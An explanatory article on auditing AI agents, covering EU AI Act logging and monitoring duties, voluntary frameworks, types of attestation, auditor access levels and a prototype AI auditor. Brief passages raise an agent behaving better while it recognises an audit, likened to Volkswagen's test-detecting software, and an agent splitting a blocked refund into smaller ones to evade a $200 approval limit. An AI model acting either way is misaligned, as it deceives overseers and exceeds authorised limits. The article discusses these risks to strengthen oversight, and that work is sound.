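| 19 | Vendor | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Employer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
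| 72 | Vendor | Collect and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its life, under a written plan |

**Article 12** requires logs that help people monitor the system and identify risks and substantial modifications. But Osborne Clarke's redline shows that the article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where logs must identify the people who verified each result. It sets none for a hiring agent, so a vendor could argue that its logs comply even if they don't show who approved a rejection. An auditor might then be unable to tell whether the company followed its own policy, as in the dispute over the coat refund.

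Articles 19 and 26 require logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, though other laws may require a longer or shorter one. The vendor must keep its technical documentation for ten years, so the description of how the agent was meant to work may still exist long after the logs of what it did have been deleted. If an applicant complains after eight months, the company might no longer have the record of her application.

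Under Article 26, the employer must also tell applicants that it is using the agent to make or assist decisions about them. If the employer has reason to think that the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and stop using the agent. The employer must monitor the agent on the basis of the vendor's instructions, which may be inadequate.

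**Article 72** makes vendors responsible for monitoring their systems after sale, although much of the data will come from employers. The Omnibus didn't change the article's date, but the article covers only high-risk systems, so it should have little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply. The amended Act replaces a planned compulsory monitoring template with guidance that includes a voluntary one, which the European Commission must publish by September 2, 2027. That leaves vendors of hiring agents three months to use the template before the high-risk rules apply to them.

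European rules require providers to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or sooner in the most severe cases, though they may send an incomplete report first. Before informing the authorities, providers must not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, but these rules would not have covered that case.

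The Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. It doesn't set the thresholds, so a vendor must decide what error rate is acceptable for a hiring agent and be ready to defend its choice.

These duties may require more than available methods can do. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026), a commentary by a Maltese lawyer, contrasts the Act's monitoring duties with NIST's finding that validated methods are lacking. It predates the Omnibus, which postponed the rules. The delay gives standard-setters more time, but they may still lack good methods in December 2027.

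### How do other official frameworks compare?

The EU rules will be binding, but much of the official guidance on agents is voluntary. Guidance from financial supervisors falls between the two, because a supervisor can put pressure on a bank that ignores it.

| Framework | Status | Main demands relevant to agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding; apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Logs, human oversight, monitoring after sale |
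| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Voluntary; published in January 2026 | Limits on autonomy and tools, human approval at important points, testing and monitoring |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 on model risk | Supervisory guidance for federally regulated financial institutions; takes effect on May 1, 2027 | Inventory, risk ratings, independent review, monitoring until retirement |

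Singapore's framework fits the refund agent most closely. It recommends that companies limit what an agent can access before release and decide which actions need a person's approval. The retailer's $200 limit does both. The framework also covers training for the people who use agents. But a company can claim to follow the framework without having to let anyone check.

Guideline E-23 comes from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises Canada's banks and insurers. It covers models that use AI, from the reasons for building them to their retirement. The retailer wouldn't have to follow it, but a Canadian bank that used a similar agent to settle card disputes probably would. The bank would also need reviewers independent of the agent's developers. Neither Singapore's framework nor the EU's monitoring article has that exact requirement.

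NIST's tenets for agent identity are voluntary too. None of these frameworks sets a maximum error rate for an agent, so two companies could follow the same one and accept very different error rates.

### What does each kind of attestation claim?

A buyer may ask for an auditor's report or a certificate, but these documents make very different claims.

| Form | What it tells the reader | Time covered |
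|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company's own auditors examined specified questions and reported to its leaders | The period they chose to review |
| Limited assurance report | An outside practitioner did limited work and found nothing to suggest that a claim is materially wrong | A date or period named in the report |
| Reasonable assurance report | An outside practitioner did more work and concluded that the claim is correct in all material respects | A date or period named in the report |
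| SOC 2 Type 1 report | A service company's controls were suitably designed | One date |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The controls were suitably designed and worked effectively | A period, often three to twelve months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company has a system for managing AI that meets the standard | Usually three years, with annual checks |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An agent and the controls around it met a standard written for agents | One year, with tests at least every three months |

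Limited and reasonable assurance come from ISAE 3000, an international standard for accountants who examine claims other than ordinary financial statements. Suppose the retailer claims that a person approved every refund above $200 in March. In a limited assurance report, the accountant might write that nothing had come to her attention to suggest otherwise. In a reasonable assurance report, she would give an opinion that the claim was correct. She would need more evidence, but her opinion still wouldn't be a guarantee.

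"Reasonable" doesn't correspond to a fixed failure rate either. Suppose the accountant checks 60 randomly chosen large refunds and finds an approval for each. By the rule of three, up to about 5% of large refunds could still lack one. That result may meet her standard for testing a control, but supporting the retailer's claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 refunds breach policy would take about 3,000 randomly chosen refunds with no breaches.

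The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria for SOC 2. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company being audited decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. Processing integrity is the most relevant to refunds because it covers whether the system processes transactions accurately and with authorisation. If the agent's vendor left it out, a clean SOC 2 report would be weak evidence that the agent pays the right amount.

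**ISO/IEC 42001** is a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and Gauci notes that it requires documented monitoring. Certifiers check whether the company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, monitors its systems and corrects problems. They don't certify that a particular agent makes few mistakes. Two retailers could both hold the certificate even if one's agent pays the wrong amount in 0.1% of refunds and the other's in 3%. The certificate also doesn't show, on its own, that a company complies with the AI Act.

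AIUC-1 comes closer to certifying behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for AI agents, developed the standard, which covers security, safety, reliability and other areas. Outside testers try to make the agent fail, and they repeat the tests every three months. This is more relevant to the refund agent than a check of management procedures alone. But the agent would complete 150,000 runs between tests, perhaps in several configurations. A retailer that buys a certified agent should ask which version was tested, which tools the agent could use and what the testers found.

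A certificate based only on tests may show that the agent resisted attacks in March, but not that anyone at the retailer would notice if it later stopped resisting them. ISO/IEC 42001 has the opposite weakness, so a buyer needs evidence about both the agent and the people who run it.

### How much can an outside auditor see?

Vadlamani and colleagues divide auditors by their access. Outside researchers and users usually have black-box access, so they can send inputs and read outputs. Trusted outside auditors typically have grey-box access, which includes some documents and internal information. Internal teams can have white-box access, which covers the whole system. Regulators may have grey-box or white-box access. Vadlamani and colleagues don't test what auditors can find at each level, but the refund agent suggests some answers.

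| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | How the agent handled the auditor's own complaints | Refunds to other customers, approvals, which configuration answered |
| Records and configuration | Whether payments match approvals; where the $200 limit sits; how often a sample of runs broke policy | Events missing from every record; what the agent would do in new situations |
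| Full access | How the agent responds to faults, attacks and old complaints when testers rerun them safely | Failures too rare for the tests to find; the inner workings of a model hosted by another company |

**Queries alone** can prove that a failure is possible. If an auditor returns a $60 kettle and receives a $340 refund, she doesn't need the agent's code to know something went wrong. Showing that failures are rare is much harder. If she bought and returned 300 kettles, for $18,000 before refunds, and found no mistakes, the failure rate for returns like hers would probably be below 1%, but only if the retailer hadn't changed the agent during the test or recognised her as a tester. She still wouldn't know how often the agent pays fraudsters.

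**With records and configuration,** the auditor could compare every large refund with its approval and the payment ledger. She could also read the refund tool's code to see whether it checks the approved amount. This would have exposed the fault behind the $340 coat refund before the retailer lost any money. But if she can't run the agent, she can't see whether it would split a blocked refund into two smaller ones.

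With full access, she can try it in a copy of the system with payments disabled. But if the model runs on another company's servers, the retailer can't let her inspect the model or confirm that its provider hasn't changed it.

EU regulators will have powers that private auditors lack. They can request a high-risk system's logs from its provider and get full access to its documentation and the data used to develop it. They can demand source code only when they need it to judge compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. If a regulator can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the EU's AI Office, which must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. These powers could help a regulator investigating a hiring agent, but not an auditor hired by the employer.

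### An auditor that refuses to certify what it can't see

To report honestly, an auditor needs a verdict for cases where the evidence is unavailable. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* describes a July 2026 prototype that includes such a verdict. An agent built by staff in an aerospace company's legal department prompted the work. When someone asked how they would know if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would receive the alert, nobody could answer.

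The prototype is a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions. It reads a description of an agent, whatever evidence of the configuration the company provides, some example tasks and, if available, transcripts of past runs. It then works out what the agent depends on and decides whether the agent is ready for use. The researchers instructed it to separate confirmed findings from risks and unknowns, and never to claim that it had checked settings it couldn't see. They tested it on six scenarios:

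| Scenario | Status of the evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A required document is unavailable | Confirmed | Not ready |
| A required field is missing from the output | Confirmed | Not ready |
| A transcript shows a tool error | Confirmed | Not ready |
| The agent has no valid owner | Confirmed | Not ready until it has one |
| Nobody can tell whether a source is up to date | Unknown | Unknown; the owner should test it |
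| The agent's private configuration isn't open to inspection | Not externally verifiable | No certification; list the evidence needed |

All six verdicts matched the answers the researchers had written in advance. This is very limited evidence, because the researchers also invented the scenarios. Even if the six had been a random sample of real cases, the prototype's error rate could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Every scenario also contained a problem, so the test doesn't measure how often the prototype would reject a healthy agent. The researchers call it an initial feasibility assessment and leave tests on independently reported failures to future work.

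A verdict of "unable to verify" is still useful. Suppose a vendor hosts the refund agent and says that its refund tool enforces the $200 limit. An auditor who can't inspect the tool shouldn't repeat the vendor's claim as a finding. She should report that she couldn't verify it and ask for access to the code or a test account where she can attempt a $201 refund. A buyer can act on that report, whereas a "pass" would hide the fact that the auditor hadn't verified the limit.

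The same verdict would apply to the prototype itself. OpenAI hosts it, and the researchers behind it say the platform can't export its full configuration for others to inspect. They have published the instructions, scenarios and edited results. Outsiders can therefore repeat the test, but they can't confirm everything about the version that produced those results.

### Does an AI auditor need auditing?

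The prototype's researchers accept that an AI auditor can suffer from the same model changes and tool failures as the agents it checks. They suggest testing it with a fixed set of regression tests, having several agents cross-check one another and collecting monitoring data from the platform. So far, people have to check the auditor's logs by hand. Vadlamani and colleagues also ask who audits the auditor when it is a separate AI model, and see this as a reason for their statistical approach.

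The retailer can measure an AI auditor's error rates the same way it measures a grader's, and measure them again whenever the auditor's model or instructions change. Even with a second AI auditor, people would still have to check a sample of the evidence, because both models could make the same mistakes.

### Who pays, who selects the evidence and who is liable?

A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, who may lose the client by reporting too many faults. Internal auditors have a similar problem because the company pays their salaries. Reporting to the board gives them some protection from the managers they audit.

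In a few cases, EU law doesn't let the provider of an AI system choose the assessor it pays. The AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If such a system needs an outside assessment before sale, the European Commission assigns the work to an authorised assessor, known as a notified body, and can withdraw it immediately if the assessor does it badly. The provider still pays the assessor directly but can't threaten to choose another.

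This arrangement will rarely apply to business agents. For the uses in Annex III, the Act currently involves outside assessors only for biometric systems, so the vendor of a hiring agent assesses its own product. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies in which an assessor can be authorised, but the listing doesn't require anyone to hire one.

**Who selects the evidence** can matter as much as who pays for it. The accountant's 60 clean refunds would be weak evidence if the retailer had picked them. The auditor should draw the sample herself from the full list of payments in the ledger. She should also check what the audit leaves out, because a company can obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for one department while its riskiest agent runs in another.

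A certificate doesn't transfer the retailer's legal duties to the auditor. Whether an injured customer can also sue the auditor depends on national law, and contracts often limit what the auditor owes even to the client. An insurer, by contrast, may have to pay when an insured agent fails, which gives it a reason to look for faults, although it also earns money by selling more policies.

### Does outside audit discipline companies or certify paperwork?

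Supporters argue that a company behaves better when somebody else will check its claims. Even before the auditor arrives, the retailer would have to define a breach, find the missing approvals and decide who is responsible for them.

The best evidence for this comes from pollution control. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues changed how industrial plants in Gujarat, India, were audited. Normally, each plant chose and paid its auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in that group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

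The experiment supports both sides, because outside audits changed how the plants behaved, but only once the auditors no longer depended on the plants. The researchers made several changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed. An emissions reading is also easier to recheck than a hiring agent's judgement of an applicant.

Certification can miss serious problems. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, approved the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. The inspectors announced their visits in advance and didn't examine the implants. In 2017, the European Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not generally require such certifiers to make surprise visits or test products unless they had signs that something was wrong. An auditor who reads the retailer's refund policy without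 comparing payments with approvals could similarly miss a fault.

Testing the product isn't always enough. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the tests and reduced pollution during them. An agent that recognises an audit could similarly behave better while it lasts, even if nobody planned this, so an auditor should include records of ordinary use from before the audit began.

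No published study appears to show whether companies that submit their agents to outside audits have fewer failures. Insurers may be the first to hold useful data, because they can compare claims from customers with and without certificates. But careful companies are probably more likely to seek a certificate, so a simple comparison would make certification look more effective than it is.
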